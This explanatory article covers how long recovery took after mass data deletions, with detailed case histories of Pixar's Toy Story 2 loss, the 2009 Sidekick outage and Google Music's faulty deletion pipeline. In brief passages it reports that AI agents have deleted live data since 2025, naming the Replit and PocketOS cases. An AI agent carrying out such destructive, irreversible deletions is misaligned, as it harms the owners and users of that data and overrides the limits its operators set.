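# How long recovery took after mass deletions by scripts, operators and AI agents

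## What deletion and recovery involve

A mass deletion is the removal of a large body of live data in one operation, usually within seconds or minutes. Live data is stored in production, the system that customers or staff use. Engineers test changes in staging, a separate copy. An operator may type the wrong command, a script may work through the wrong list, or a default setting may remove something its owner wanted to keep. Since 2025, some deletions have come from AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software. Operators, scripts and agents all use credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program act on a system. A database that receives a valid credential carries out the command whether a person or a program sent it.

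Recovering data takes far longer than deleting it. Recovery time runs from the deletion until the last affected user has a working system again, and in the best documented cases it has ranged from hours to weeks. Some data was never recovered. Even a complete restore usually loses recent work, because the surviving copy is older than the accident. The period of missing work is called the data-loss window. Engineers set targets for both recovery time and the data-loss window in advance. *Data Integrity*, a set of University of Washington course slides, describes the two quantities as how long it takes to get data back online after a failure and how much data the owner can tolerate losing.

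Mistakes of this kind are common enough that large companies plan for them. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping its services running, describes a study of 19 data recoveries at the company. The study found that software bugs caused the most common losses that users noticed, either by deleting data or by breaking the links between records. The worst sudden deletions came from developers who were working on deletion jobs and did not know the existing code. Google is a very large company that writes most of its own software, so a mistyped command may be the more likely accident at a small firm.

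### Deleting a file, a database and an account

On Linux and similar systems, a directory stores a file's name and a link to its contents, which are kept separately. The Open Group's *unlink*, part of the common standard for Unix-like systems, defines deletion as the removal of that link. Once no link remains and no running program has the file open, the system frees the space, but the old contents usually stay on the disk until something else overwrites them. Deletion is quick because it changes only a few file system records, whereas a restore has to copy every byte.

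The usual Linux command for deleting files is `rm`. According to its manual page, GNU's *rm(1)*, the option `-r` removes a directory with everything inside it and `-f` turns off every prompt, so one short command can delete years of files without confirmation. According to the same page, someone with enough expertise or time might recover some of the contents. Recovery is unlikely on a busy production server, because new data keeps overwriting the freed space.

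In PostgreSQL, a widely used free database system, the *DROP DATABASE* command removes a database's catalog entries and deletes the directory that holds its data. According to the PostgreSQL manual, the command cannot be undone, and it fails while anyone else is connected to the database unless the operator adds the word FORCE.

Many companies rent their databases from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), where a single deletion can also remove the backups. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, a customer deleting a database chooses whether to take a final snapshot (a saved image of a disk or database at one moment) and whether to keep the automated backups. Customers who choose not to keep the automated backups lose those in the same region (the group of data centres where the database ran), but automated backups in another region and snapshots taken by hand survive.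 A database set up through AWS's web console starts with deletion protection on, and the console's delete form requires the words "delete me". On the command line, once protection is off, one command deletes the database, and one of its options skips the final snapshot. AWS advises customers who delete a database by mistake to contact support immediately, since recovery might be possible for up to six days.

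A cloud account contains the databases, the disks and often their backups. AWS lets a customer reopen a closed account for 90 days, then permanently deletes its contents. An organisation with many accounts can close only 10% of them in any 30 days, though the limit is never below ten accounts or above 1,000. This restricts how many accounts a runaway script could close.

Google Cloud deletes data in stages. When a customer shuts down a project, the container for a set of cloud resources, Google Cloud first suspends it and may hold the data for up to 30 days. It describes only this stage as time for undoing an accident. It then erases the data, which generally takes about two months from the request for live systems and up to six months for Google's own backups. It may also destroy the encryption keys early, which makes the data unreadable even in backups that still exist.

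The 30-day hold is a soft delete, which marks or hides the data and removes it only after a waiting period. A hard delete removes the data at once, with no undo in the system that held it. The data may still be recoverable if a copy exists somewhere else.

A soft delete keeps data recoverable for a waiting period, which Google says is commonly 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. In its experience, users or staff report most account hijackings and data problems within 60 days. Google Cloud's file-storage service has kept deleted data for seven days by default since March 2024, according to *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*. Keeping deleted data forever would add storage costs, and a service that promises privacy has to destroy what its users delete. New code can also bypass the soft delete and remove data directly, so Google recommends designing the software to make this hard for developers who do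 not know the system.

### Which copies survive

Most production databases have at least one replica, a running copy that repeats every change to the original. Replicas protect against machine failure and share the work of answering users. They offer very little protection against a mistaken deletion, because the replica repeats the deletion too, often within seconds. Google calls "we have replication" a "classic but flawed" answer to the question of whether a backup exists.

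A replica doesn't protect against a command that empties a table, but it can survive the deletion of the original server. If a customer deletes a whole AWS database server, AWS turns each replica in the same region into an independent database.

A time-delayed replica repeats the same changes some hours late. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, describes one in *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019). PostgreSQL writes every change to a log, and GitLab's delayed replica applied that log eight hours behind the original. In October 2018 a user deleted a label, which also deleted the record of which issues and proposed code changes carried it. GitLab's engineers paused the replica before the deletion reached it, let it catch up to just before the mistake, exported the lost records and imported them into production. Catching up took 50 minutes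 and the whole job took 90. The 90 minutes are counted from when the engineers began work, so the recovery time as defined above was longer.

The alternative was to fetch a full backup of about 2 terabytes, which took GitLab roughly five hours, and then replay up to 24 hours of logged changes. The delay saved a lot of time, but only because someone noticed the deletion within eight hours. If engineers choose a recovery point that is slightly too late, the replica also performs the deletion and they have to start again. On AWS, promoting a delayed replica to be the main database applies all the waiting changes at once, including the deletion.

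A snapshot stays as it was when taken, so later deletions inside the database do not change it. Snapshots can be quick to take because, according to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshots*, each new disk snapshot saves only the blocks that have changed since the previous one. AWS does not back up EBS disks automatically, so a customer who never set up snapshots has none. Snapshots are also often stored in the same account as the original, where a credential with enough permissions can delete both.

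An offline backup is a copy kept for restoring lost data, stored on something that the live system cannot write to, such as a tape in a store room. It is the hardest kind of copy to destroy by accident and generally the slowest to use. Google illustrates this trade-off with rough figures in which a change reaches a replica in seconds, exporting a snapshot of the database may take 40 minutes, and a full backup of the underlying disks may take hours. Restoring from that snapshot could lose up to 40 minutes of work, and restoring from the full backup could lose hours.

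Recovery after an accident depends on whether an independent copy exists, meaning one that the deleting command, account or fault could not reach. Whether a copy is independent depends on the accident as much as on the technology. A manual AWS snapshot survives the command that deletes its database, but it is deleted with the rest of the account's contents 90 days after the account is closed.

### The five stages of recovery

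Recovery time divides into five stages, which often overlap.

1. Noticing. Staff or customers usually see quickly that a whole database has gone. Slow losses are worse: the hardest cases in Google's study came to light weeks or months after the faulty code went live.
2. Stopping the damage and choosing a method. Someone has to halt the script, revoke the credential or pause the replica, and then decide what to restore from. Putting the entire system back to an older copy is simple, but it discards all the work since. Extracting only the lost records and merging them into the live system keeps that work, at the price of more effort.
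3. Copying data back. Bytes travel from the surviving copy to the production system, and the system replays any logged changes that came after the copy.
4. Reconnecting the data to the systems that refer to it. GitLab's label would have been of little use without its links to the issues that carried it. The difficulty grows when a company backs up several stores separately, because a restored file may have no matching entry in the live index, or the reverse.
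5. Checking the result. GitLab rehearses this stage every day. It restores its application databases into a new server and runs queries on them, and every hour it restores a randomly chosen disk of code and looks for recent work on it.

The third stage is the only one whose length can be estimated with simple arithmetic. One terabyte is a million megabytes, so copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. That speed is plausible, since GitLab's copy of 2 terabytes in five hours averaged about 110 megabytes a second.

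The other four stages add to the transfer time. Suppose, for illustration, that staff need half an hour to notice the deletion, an hour to stop the damage and choose a method, two hours to reconnect everything and an hour to check it. With 2.8 hours of transfer, the recovery takes 7.3 hours. A connection twice as fast would save 1.4 hours.

For very large datasets, copying takes up most of the recovery time. Google calculates that one process reading 700 petabytes (700,000 terabytes) at 300 megabytes a second would need about eight decades. Engineers can shorten this by splitting the data into parts that many machines copy at once, but they have to arrange that before the accident. Recovery also depends on how a company makes its backups. If it made its last full backup three years ago and has saved only small daily additions since, it has to restore more than 1,000 pieces in order, and any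 of them could be bad.

A backup may be incomplete or empty, there may be too few spare machines to load it onto, or it may sit in a vault that is closed at night. These faults can stay hidden for years, then appear during a recovery and lengthen its second or third stage. Google insists on rehearsing restores because of this risk.

### The choice of cases

The evidence below comes from eleven cases between 1998 and 2026. Each involved a mass loss of live data, with a documented cause and either a documented recovery or a documented failure to recover. These conditions skew the sample, because a company that quickly restores an emptied table from a snapshot has no reason to tell anyone, and a company that loses everything and closes may leave nobody to write the account. The recovery times are therefore poor evidence of how long a typical recovery takes, but better evidence of what takes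 up the time in a difficult one.

Most of the accounts also come from the organisation at fault. Its engineers have logs and exact times that outsiders lack, but the organisation has an interest in showing that its staff worked hard and its safeguards mostly held. The times and quantities in these accounts are therefore more trustworthy than the explanations of why something went wrong, particularly where a customer and a supplier blame each other.

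In 2009, the Sidekick phone service lost access to its customers' data through a storage failure, not a deletion. It belongs with the other ten cases because its operators also had to find a usable copy of the data and get it back to the people who needed it.

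## Toy Story 2, 1998: a film restored from a home computer

In 1998 Pixar lost about 90% of the working files for *Toy Story 2*, and its staff needed roughly a week and a half to get the film back. Most of the detail comes from Oren Jacob, then an associate technical director on the film, who was interviewed for The Next Web's *How Pixar's Toy Story 2 was deleted twice* (2012) and wrote his own account, *How Toy Story 2 Was Deleted*. In that account he warned that he was working from a "foggy memory" of the late 1990s. He had left Pixar by then and said that no publicity department had edited his answer.

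### One command on an open network

Pixar's computers calculated each frame of the film from files that described the characters, sets, lighting and movement. Jacob and a colleague were looking at the folder for Woody, the film's cowboy hero. It held about 40 files, and when they looked again it held four. They moved up a level and watched the other characters' folders disappear as well. Jacob telephoned the machine room and told the staff to unplug the server's power and network cables.

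The cause was most likely the command `rm -r -f *`, which deletes everything in the current folder, including its subfolders. Run in the top folder of a film project, it would delete the whole project. According to Maxwell's *A Coding Mishap Nearly Wiped Out A Beloved Pixar Masterpiece*, which relays a 2026 Wall Street Journal retelling, technical staff used the command to free up space in their personal folders and also had access to the film's master drive.

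Staff restarted the server a few hours later and found that the project took up only 10% of the space it should have. That 10% probably survived because `rm` deletes files in sequence and the power went off before it finished.

Jacob told The Next Web that the mistake could have come from almost any terminal. About 150 people were working on *Toy Story 2* and another 200 to 250 were finishing *A Bug's Life*, all on one network. Nearly everyone on *Toy Story 2* had to read and change files on the master machine to do their jobs. Limiting each person to the files they needed would have taken administrators a lot of time, especially near a deadline. Pixar never found out who made the mistake. According to TechSpot, Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull told the Journal that the person might not even have known they did it.

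Nobody was very alarmed at first. Files had disappeared before, and when someone deleted most of the ants from *A Bug's Life*, the studio restored them from its backups.

### The restore that looked complete

Pixar backed up its files to tape but did not regularly test the tapes. According to The Next Web, the backup could not grow beyond 4 gigabytes, and the film's data had grown to about 10. The system should have recorded an error at that limit, but the error log was on the same full volume, so it stayed at zero bytes. To an administrator, it might have looked the same as the log of a successful backup.

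What happened to the data after that is less clear. According to The Next Web, new files pushed older ones off the backup. But the problem later came to light partly because people who had reached version 420 of a shot found themselves back at version 20, which suggests that the newest work had never reached the tape. Jacob wrote only that a full disk was hiding the errors, and qualified this with "if my memory serves".

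Staff restored the film from tape within 48 hours. To test it, they rendered around 2,000 frames, one for each shot. This was a sensible test, because a missing model, texture or light should produce an error or an obviously wrong picture. The frames looked fine, so the team concluded that it had lost about a week of work, and the crew came back.

Odd errors appeared over the next several days. Many involved an "attach", the step in which an object passes from one part of a character to another, as when Woody's hat moves from his head to his hand. The team then compared shots and found that the restored film was incomplete.

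Jacob said he could not explain why the test frames had come out properly. They may have looked right partly because a single frame shows no movement, so a broken attach can go unnoticed. The test also covered only 2,000 frames, under 2% of the roughly 130,000 in a 90-minute film. A frame built from an old version of a file can also look just as good as one built from the latest version. The team had written software to check the restored files, but Jacob said they wrote it in a hurry, without a clean copy of the project to compare against, and that it missed several important kinds of error.

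This last problem is hard to avoid after a deletion. If Pixar had rehearsed a restore while the original was on the server, staff could have compared the two file by file and seen what was missing. After the deletion, they could only judge the copy by whether it seemed to work.

The crew had spent up to a week building on unreliable files, and Pixar had to discard that work. The tapes were bad too. Jacob recalled that if 10% of the film was missing from the tapes, nobody knew which 10%. The studio sent the crew home again.

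### Susman's home computer

About 30 people met to discuss what to do. Jacob wrote that the only option was to go back about two months, to the last full backup they thought might work. After about 45 minutes, Galyn Susman, the film's supervising technical director, said she had a copy at home.

Susman had recently had a baby and was working from home on a Silicon Graphics workstation. The studio had copied the whole film onto the machine over its own network, then sent updates over her home internet line, which was about as fast as two 56-kilobit modems. At that speed, sending 10 gigabytes back to the studio would have taken more than eight days. Susman and Jacob instead drove to her house, wrapped the computer in blankets, belted it into the back seat of her Volvo and drove back at about 35 miles an hour. Staff copied the whole drive as soon as the machine started.

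Nobody had made the home copy to serve as an independent backup, and TechSpot notes that it was not part of Pixar's formal backup system. It survived because it was on a separate machine that was updated only occasionally.

The home copy was about two weeks old, and it did not settle the matter by itself. The team compared it with the two-month-old backup and found too many inconsistencies to trust either one completely. They decided to assemble a new set of files by hand, using three sources: the old backup, Susman's copy, and a collection of scraps from failed renders, animators' own backup folders and other machines around the building. Jacob described how they sorted the files:

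- If a file was identical in the old backup and Susman's copy, they accepted it.
- If a file was only in Susman's copy, they assumed it was new and accepted it.
- If a file was only in the old backup, they checked it by hand, because the crew rarely deleted files from a production.
- If the two versions differed, or someone had changed the file since Susman's last update, they also checked it by hand.

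This gave them about 70,000 files they felt good about and 30,000 to check. Jacob rounded the total down to 100,000 to keep the arithmetic simple.

Ten or twelve people worked from Friday until Monday morning, sleeping in shifts at the studio. Each received a printed list of about 500 files to get through in eight hours, or just under a minute per file. Some wrote scripts that opened the comparison windows 20 at a time, but a person still had to look at every file and choose the best version. At that pace, 30,000 files take 480 hours of work, or 40 to 48 hours each for a team of that size. That is very hard to do in a weekend but possible, so Jacob's figures are at least consistent with each other.

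The crew then test-rendered every shot, and only about a dozen failed. They fixed those and carried on. More than several percent of the files were never recovered, and many saved earlier versions were also lost. Jacob said he did not know how the film could work without the missing files.

### How long it took

No account gives a total, but the stages add up to between nine and twelve days.

| Stage | Time |
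|---|---|
| Shutting down the server, restoring from tape and testing | About 2 days |
| Working on the restored files until the fault became clear | Several days to a week |
| Fetching Susman's computer, then sorting and checking files | About 3 days |
| Fixing the dozen failed shots | Unknown |

Copying the data took up little of the recovery time, since 10 gigabytes takes less than three hours to copy even at one megabyte a second. The team spent most of the time discovering that the first restore had failed and then checking files by hand. If the first test had caught the fault, they might have had the film back in about five days.

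The bad restore also wasted far more labour than the weekend of checking took. If all 150 people on the film lost a week, together they lost almost three years of one person's work, compared with about a quarter of a year for the weekend's 480 hours.

### Where the accounts differ

Catmull describes the deletion, the discovery that the backups had failed and the trip to Susman's house in *Creativity, Inc.* (2014), in a passage that Walker (2015) reprints in *Deleting Toy Story 2*. He leaves out the first restore and the week of work that followed it, so a reader would assume that the whole recovery took a day or two. Jacob's version is more reliable here because he did the work himself, and his interview and written account both include the failed restore.

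The date is uncertain. Jacob told The Next Web that it was probably 1998. Catmull, in *The Toy Story 2 Disaster*, a slightly longer extract from the same book, puts it in "the winter of 1998", which could mean either end of the year. Legends Revealed's *Was Nearly All of Toy Story 2 Accidentally Deleted Nine Months In* (2013) says early 1998. Early 1998 fits better because other staff were still finishing *A Bug's Life*, released that autumn, and because Jacob said Pixar rewrote *Toy Story 2* "some months later", and that rewrite began in December. But that date fits badly with Catmull's statement that the deletion erased two years of work.

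The accounts also disagree about how long the backups had been failing. Pixar first told the story publicly in a short film on the *Toy Story* Blu-ray discs, according to *How Pixar Almost Deleted Toy Story 2*. In that version, the backups had been failing for a month, according to Techdirt's *How Toy Story 2 Almost Got Deleted*. Jacob's team went back two months to find a backup it thought might work, so the problem may have lasted two months. Legends Revealed says the backup reached its limit four or five months into production, which was nine or ten months along when the files were deleted. That would mean about five months of bad backups. It gives no source for this, and Jacob was there, so one to two months is more likely.

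Catmull wrote that rebuilding the film would have taken thirty people a full year. The Blu-ray film gave a similar figure of 20 to 30 person-years. Pixar still had the two-month-old backup, so if that backup was sound, the studio stood to lose two months of work. For a crew of 150, that is 25 person-years, which is within the Blu-ray film's range. The estimate could therefore be about right even though the whole film was never at stake.

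Techdirt reported, after Jacob's correction, that the studio lost the master copies of the characters, sets and animation, although some retellings suggest that the finished picture was erased. The popular image of Woody losing his hat and then his boots dramatizes what two engineers saw, which was a list of files getting shorter. Most productions exist only as working files like these until they are finished, and a Swedish television season was lost in the same way in 2026.

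Smaller details have also changed in the retelling. Orr (2012), in *Pixar's billion-dollar delete button nearly lost Toy Story 2 animation*, says that Jacob and Susman carried equipment from Pixar to her house, but the journey went the other way. Catmull says that Susman's machine copied the film automatically once a week, while Maxwell, relaying the Journal, says that she took the computer to the office each week and downloaded the latest version. Either way, an update in the week after the deletion might have put the incomplete files on her machine. Luckily, she seems to have missed at least one update, because her copy was about two weeks old.

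### What the rescue saved

Catmull wrote that Pixar's priorities afterwards were to restore the film, fix the backup system and make the deletion command harder to reach. Finding and punishing the person who ran the command was not one of them. The administrators brought a new backup plan to the next big production meeting.

Pixar later chose to discard most of the restored film. In December 1998, after *A Bug's Life* had come out, the studio's senior filmmakers watched *Toy Story 2* and decided that it was not good enough. They rewrote it over the winter holiday, and the crew remade it in nine months to meet a fixed release date. Jacob said that the crew kept the main characters, Andy's bedroom and one sequence in a toy shop, but replaced effectively all of the animation and camera work.

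It is hard to say how much the weekend of checking mattered, because audiences never saw most of the recovered shots. Legends Revealed argues that the rescue was still important because the character work carried over and because a studio that had spent 1998 rebuilding the first version would have had no time to make the second. The first point is well supported, since Jacob lists the characters among the things that stayed. The second assumes that Pixar would have rebuilt a film its leaders would soon reject, but they might instead have looked at the story sooner and started the new version early. Catmull told the Journal that Pixar did not have the resources to survive a long delay, so losing several months would have been dangerous whichever version the studio was making.

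## Sidekick, 2009: phone data declared lost and then mostly recovered

In October 2009 T-Mobile and Microsoft told owners of the Sidekick smartphone that any contacts, calendar entries and photos missing from their phones were almost certainly permanently lost. Five days later Microsoft said it had recovered most or all of this data. It began returning contacts to customers 18 days after the failure, and some customers were still missing photos after more than six weeks.

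### Why a flat battery could erase a phone

T-Mobile USA sold the Sidekick and its data service, but the servers belonged to Danger, the phone's creator. Microsoft had bought Danger the year before. CRN's *Is Microsoft Shirking Its Sidekick Duties?* put the purchase price at $500 million and the number of subscribers at about one million.

Most phones of the time kept their data when the battery ran out. The Sidekick could lose all its personal data, then download it again from the servers over the wireless network, according to Associated Press' *T-Mobile resumes sale of Sidekicks after data loss* (2009). PhoneArena's *T-Mobile, Microsoft both now say that Sidekick owners could get data returned* adds that switching the phone off or resetting it had the same effect. This did no harm while the servers worked, but once they failed, the copy in each phone's memory was the last one its owner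 could reach, and it lasted only as long as the phone had power.

Marco Arment, a software developer, thought this design was the worst mistake in the affair. In *The lesson of the Sidekick failure* (2009) he argued that it turned an inconvenient outage into a loss of data. An e-mail program that treats its server as the master copy still keeps its local messages after a restart, whereas the Sidekick erased its local copy. His argument is convincing for anything that was on a phone when the servers failed. Keeping that data on the phone would not have helped someone who lost or broke the phone during the outage, so Danger still needed a sound backup.

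### The first eight days

Microsoft (2009) dated the service interruption to Friday 2 October, while ABC News' *Sidekick Disaster Shows Data's Not Safe in the 'Cloud'* (2009) gave 1 October. Hiptop3, a Sidekick fan site, reported on 2 October that the trouble had begun late the night before or early that morning, which would account for both dates. T-Mobile expected to fix the problem "shortly".

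According to CRN, T-Mobile's support staff made things worse by telling customers to restart their phones or take out the battery. This is standard advice for a misbehaving phone, but on a Sidekick it erased the data, and the servers could not restore it. By 5 October, Hiptop3 was addressing readers who had spent the weekend with an empty address book after a reset.

AppleInsider reported that service began to return on 6 October, but without the missing data. On 10 October T-Mobile told customers not to remove the battery, reset the phone or let it lose power. It wrote that it "continued" to advise this, so it had probably given some warning earlier. Anyone who had followed the restart advice in the first few days had already lost the copy of their data on the phone.

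Customers whose phones still had their data could also lose it. A post on the Privacy Forum, an internet discussion list, pointed out that these phones were not backing up to the unstable servers, so anything added since the failure existed only on the phone. Hiptop3's *What Caused the Sidekick Fail?* (2009) explained how to copy contacts by sending each one in a separate e-mail to an address on another computer. The site also suggested switching on any old Sidekick, in case it still held an earlier address book.

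Gizmodo's *Sidekick Data Fiasco* relayed three forum posts from customers who ignored the warning, switched off their phones and found that their lost contacts had come back. Others tried this and their phones would not start. The three successes suggest that the servers still held at least some readable records, but recommending the method would have been reckless.

### "Almost certainly" lost

On 10 October, T-Mobile announced that, according to the latest assessment from Microsoft and Danger, any personal information no longer on a customer's phone had "almost certainly" been lost and the chance of recovering it was "extremely low". Engineers were still looking for a way to recover it. Zeman's (2009) news report on the announcement, *T-Mobile and Microsoft*, had a less cautious headline, which ended "Sidekick User Data is Gone".

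Within two days, on the evening of 12 October, T-Mobile said that some data might be recoverable after all (Zeman, 2009, *T-Mobile Attempts to Make Amends with Sidekick Customers*). On 15 October Roz Ho, the Microsoft vice-president responsible for the Sidekick, wrote to customers that the company had recovered "most, if not all" of the data (Ho, 2009, *Microsoft Confirms Data Recovery for Sidekick Users*).

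Microsoft never explained why the assessment of 10 October was so wrong. Ho's letter describes how the engineers rebuilt the system one component at a time and recovered data as they went, so on 10 October they were probably judging parts they had not yet rebuilt. Eight days without a usable copy is weak evidence that no copy exists.

Because the data had been mistakenly declared permanently lost, some customers began retyping their contacts, and Microsoft later had to give them a way to merge the new entries with the old ones. It would have been worse if the engineers had believed their own assessment and reused the disks, but they kept working. People also wrongly believed data was unrecoverable after the Replit and PocketOS deletions in 2025 and 2026, which they attributed to AI agents.

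Ho's statement may in turn have been too hopeful. She was describing the data engineers had extracted from the servers, and customers were still waiting to see what would reach their phones.

### The main database and its backup

Ho said a system failure had "created data loss in the core database and the back-up", which implies that Danger had a backup and that the same failure damaged it. She did not say how old the backup was, what equipment it was on or how it was connected to the main database. She promised a more resilient backup process to protect the integrity of future backups. eWeek's *Microsoft, T-Mobile Look to Recover Most Sidekick User Data* (2009) reported that engineers had traced the problem to hardware on Danger's servers.

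A backup can fail together with the database if it isn't an independent copy, for example because both are on the same storage equipment or because the system copies damaged records over good ones. Either fault would fit Ho's sentence, and so would several others.

Microsoft distanced its own products from the failure. It told the Los Angeles Times that Danger ran a standalone service on non-Microsoft technology, and that Microsoft's own services wrote several replicas of customers' data to different devices (Sarno, *On Sidekick troubles, Microsoft points finger at Danger, its own subsidiary*). Replicas might have protected Danger's data if a machine broke, but not if the data was corrupted. Sarno asked why Microsoft had held Danger to a different standard, and the company did not immediately reply.

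The press had a more specific story, which Microsoft did not confirm. On 10 October Hiptop3 described a rumour that Microsoft had hired Hitachi to upgrade Danger's storage area network, the shared equipment that held the data. According to the rumour, Microsoft had made no backup first and the upgrade had destroyed the storage. The site said the rumour appeared to come from several sources. A day later Engadget's *Sidekick failure rumors point fingers at outsourcing, lack of backups* (2009) repeated the story but blamed Hitachi for the missing backup.

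An anonymous source told CRN that the servers crashed during a routine upgrade and that Danger's backups were inadequate. The source's published remarks do not mention Hitachi. The source also blamed Microsoft for moving Danger's staff to Pink, a new phone project, and so may have had a grievance. AppleInsider's *Microsoft's SideKick/Pink problems blamed on dogfooding and sabotage* doubted the upgrade story, arguing that qualified engineers would not start such work without a way to reverse it. It offered its own theories, including sabotage, with no better support.

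A failed upgrade is plausible because it would explain how one event damaged two copies, and it does not conflict with Ho's letter. But the part about Hitachi rests on rumour, and outlets repeating it do not add evidence. The claim that the upgrade destroyed the storage looks wrong, or at least exaggerated, because Microsoft later recovered most of the data.

Microsoft published no full technical review. Digital Trends suggested at the time that pending lawsuits might be the reason. Outsiders therefore know how long the recovery took but very little about how the engineers did it. In the Pixar case, by contrast, Jacob explained the method in detail but nobody recorded the total time.

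### Getting the data back to customers

On 17 October Microsoft said it was running a last round of tests. The official restoration began on 20 October, five days after Ho's letter, when Microsoft opened a recovery tool on T-Mobile's website for contacts only. The tool showed customers the contacts that were on their phones as of 1 October. They could keep both the old and new sets, merge them, or keep only the contacts they had entered since then.

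For contacts that came back whole, then, the data-loss window was a day at most, but not all of them did. eWeek's *Microsoft Posts Sidekick Restore Link on T-Mobile Website* (2009) quoted one customer who recovered 64 of 300 contacts and another who recovered 34 of 62. Three customers in all complained of names without phone numbers. People with complaints are more likely to post on a forum, so these figures are not a measure of how common the problem was. The missing numbers suggest that the engineers had recovered only parts of some records, or had not joined the parts correctly.

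Photos, notes, to-do lists, purchased software and game scores took longer. In early November T-Mobile said that some customers were still waiting for data, according to CRN's *T-Mobile Resumes Sales Of Sidekick Following PR Disasters*. When the phone went back on sale on 17 November, most customers had much of their data back. Photos were arriving by e-mail instead of reappearing on the phone, according to a CNET report reposted in APH Networks' *T-Mobile resumes Sidekick sales* (2009).

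Some customers said that day that their photos were still missing, and others said they had received strangers' photos, according to eWeek's *T-Mobile Begins Selling Sidekick Again After Server Outage*. The misdirected photos had survived as files, but the system had lost the link to their owners, who suffered a breach of privacy as well as the loss of their photos.

The recovery took at least 46 days, from 2 October to 17 November, but neither company seems to have announced when the last customer's recovery was complete. Engineers took about 13 days to extract the data, and Microsoft reported success on 15 October, less than a third of the way through the recovery. Testing the data and opening the contacts tool took five more days. Returning everything else to individual customers took another 28 days or more.

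It is uncertain how many people this affected. ABC News wrote that "literally every user" had lost the records stored on the system, while Microsoft said that only a minority had lost data. They may have been describing different things, since the outage cut off all users from the servers, but customers whose phones had stayed on still had the local copy. A minority of a million people could be several hundred thousand. By 21 October neither company had published a figure, according to The Independent's *Personal contacts restored to Sidekick users* (2009).

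### Compensation and lawsuits

T-Mobile gave its Sidekick data customers a free month of service and promised a $100 card to anyone with a "significant and permanent" loss. eWeek reported that one customer asked whether the $100 could go towards the fee for leaving T-Mobile early.

Customers had filed at least two lawsuits by 15 October, which continued despite news of the recovery (Sarno, 2009, *Microsoft says lost Sidekick data will be restored to users*). In one, Maureen Thompson accused T-Mobile, Microsoft and Danger of false advertising because they had claimed to back up customers' data securely (ITPro, *Sidekick customers file lawsuits*).

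The two sides submitted a settlement to a federal court in California in November 2010. The judge found the paperwork insufficient because it did not name a claims administrator, and set the final hearing for 28 March 2011 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Requesting Amended Proposed Order Re*, 2010). The plaintiffs asked for final approval in February 2011 (Bolado, *Class Asks Court To OK T-Mobile Sidekick Settlement*, 2011).

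*T-Mobile Sidekick Class Action Settlement* (Mirando and Holter, 2011) reports that some customers who had lost data could claim a $35 gift card or a $17.50 cheque. Everyone whose service had failed could download up to 12 free items, such as ringtones and a Pac-Man game. The companies maintained that the interruption had lasted only a few days and that very few users had lost data. They said they had already given $25 or $50 to the most inconvenienced customers, and a $100 gift card plus $100 towards a new phone to the few with a significant permanent loss. Even by the companies' account, some data was never recovered.

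The settlement also required Danger to describe its current backup systems in writing, for review by a technical expert for the plaintiffs. A Danger representative would have to answer questions under oath about those systems, the number of subscribers affected and the efforts to restore their data. Microsoft had not answered these questions publicly, and the answers under the settlement were meant for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

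## Google Music, 2012, and Kyoto University, 2021: routine deletion scripts that removed too much

In February 2012, a Google program for removing songs that customers had deleted began to remove songs they had kept. In December 2021, a script meant to clear old log files at Kyoto University deleted about 34 million files from the university's supercomputer storage. Nobody mistyped a command in either case. Both programs needed permission to delete for their normal work, so access controls offered little protection. Google recovered the songs, but Kyoto University could not restore more than a third of the lost data.

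### A month of missing songs

Google Music customers could buy songs and upload their own recordings. When a customer deleted a song, Google's privacy policy required the company to remove the audio and related records within a reasonable time. A pipeline, a series of programs that each process the previous one's output, did this in bulk. The service was growing quickly, and in 2012 engineers redesigned the pipeline to make it more efficient.

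The new version of the deletion pipeline first ran on 6 February and removed records. The engineers saw nothing wrong, so they let a second stage remove the audio too. On 6 March a customer reported that the service was skipping songs that used to play. Engineers first treated this as a streaming problem. The next day one of them found that a song's record had lost its reference to the audio, and traced the loss to the deletion pipeline.

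The team switched off the pipeline and wrote a program to measure the damage. On 8 March the program showed that the pipeline had wrongly removed about 600,000 references belonging to 21,000 users. Google says the program was written hastily and the true number could have been higher.

The customer complained 29 days after the first deletions. A replica running eight hours behind, like GitLab's, would not have helped, because it would have applied those deletions weeks earlier. Even with a 30-day soft delete underneath the pipeline, the first deletions would have become permanent on 7 March, the day the engineer found the cause.

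### How the pipeline chose the wrong songs

The developers first wrongly suspected that a storage service had given the pipeline bad data. They eventually found a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

Google splits large deletion jobs across tens of thousands of machines. If they all read the live data at once, they could slow the service or crash it, so engineers often have them work from a temporary copy. This is safe only if the copy is the right age. In Google's example, the second stage of a pipeline runs three hours after the first, on the assumption that the first has finished. As the data grows, the first stage takes longer, and eventually the second stage starts before its data is ready.

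Google Music's pipeline originally had wide margins against this fault. When its early stages slowed down, engineers sped up the pipeline so that Google could keep meeting its privacy requirements. That made the fault more likely, and the redesign then increased the risk further. Even then, the pipeline handled the vast majority of songs correctly, so a small test would probably have missed the problem.

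Google could not leave the pipeline off, because customers who had deleted songs were entitled to have them removed, but turning it back on before fixing the fault would have destroyed more songs. Developers therefore looked for the fault while other engineers started the recovery.

Afterwards Google redesigned the pipeline again and improved its monitoring. It recommends an alarm that goes off when total deletions across all users pass an extreme level, such as ten times the 95th percentile of past rates. It is unclear whether that alarm would have caught this fault, because the pipeline was meant to delete very large numbers of songs and Google does not say how many correct deletions it made alongside the 600,000 wrong ones.

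### Bringing back 5,337 tapes

Google had backed up the audio to encrypted tapes and trucked them to offsite storage, which had more room. The pipeline could not reach the tapes. To restore the songs, Google had to work out which backup held each file and which tapes held each backup.

The tape team received the emergency request at 4:34 p.m. on 8 March. The tape software could not handle a single restore of that size, so the engineers split the work into 5,475 restore jobs. Requesting them by hand at one command a minute would have taken almost four days, so the engineers wrote a program that finished the requests by midnight on 9 March. Four hours later the system produced a list of 5,337 tapes, which trucks delivered over the next eight hours.

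Meanwhile, technicians had taken several tape libraries (machines that store and read tapes) out of service and removed thousands of tapes to make space. They loaded the arriving tapes by hand, which earlier rehearsals had shown to be hundreds of times faster than using the libraries' robots for very large restores.

Google had estimated that the restore would take two days. By the morning of 10 March it had copied back only 74% of the files, partly because an outside supplier had left 1,862 tapes off the trucks. Another 17 tapes were faulty. Google had written the backups with enough redundancy to rebuild the missing parts, but it had to send trucks for more tapes to do so. By the next morning the restore was more than 99.95% complete.

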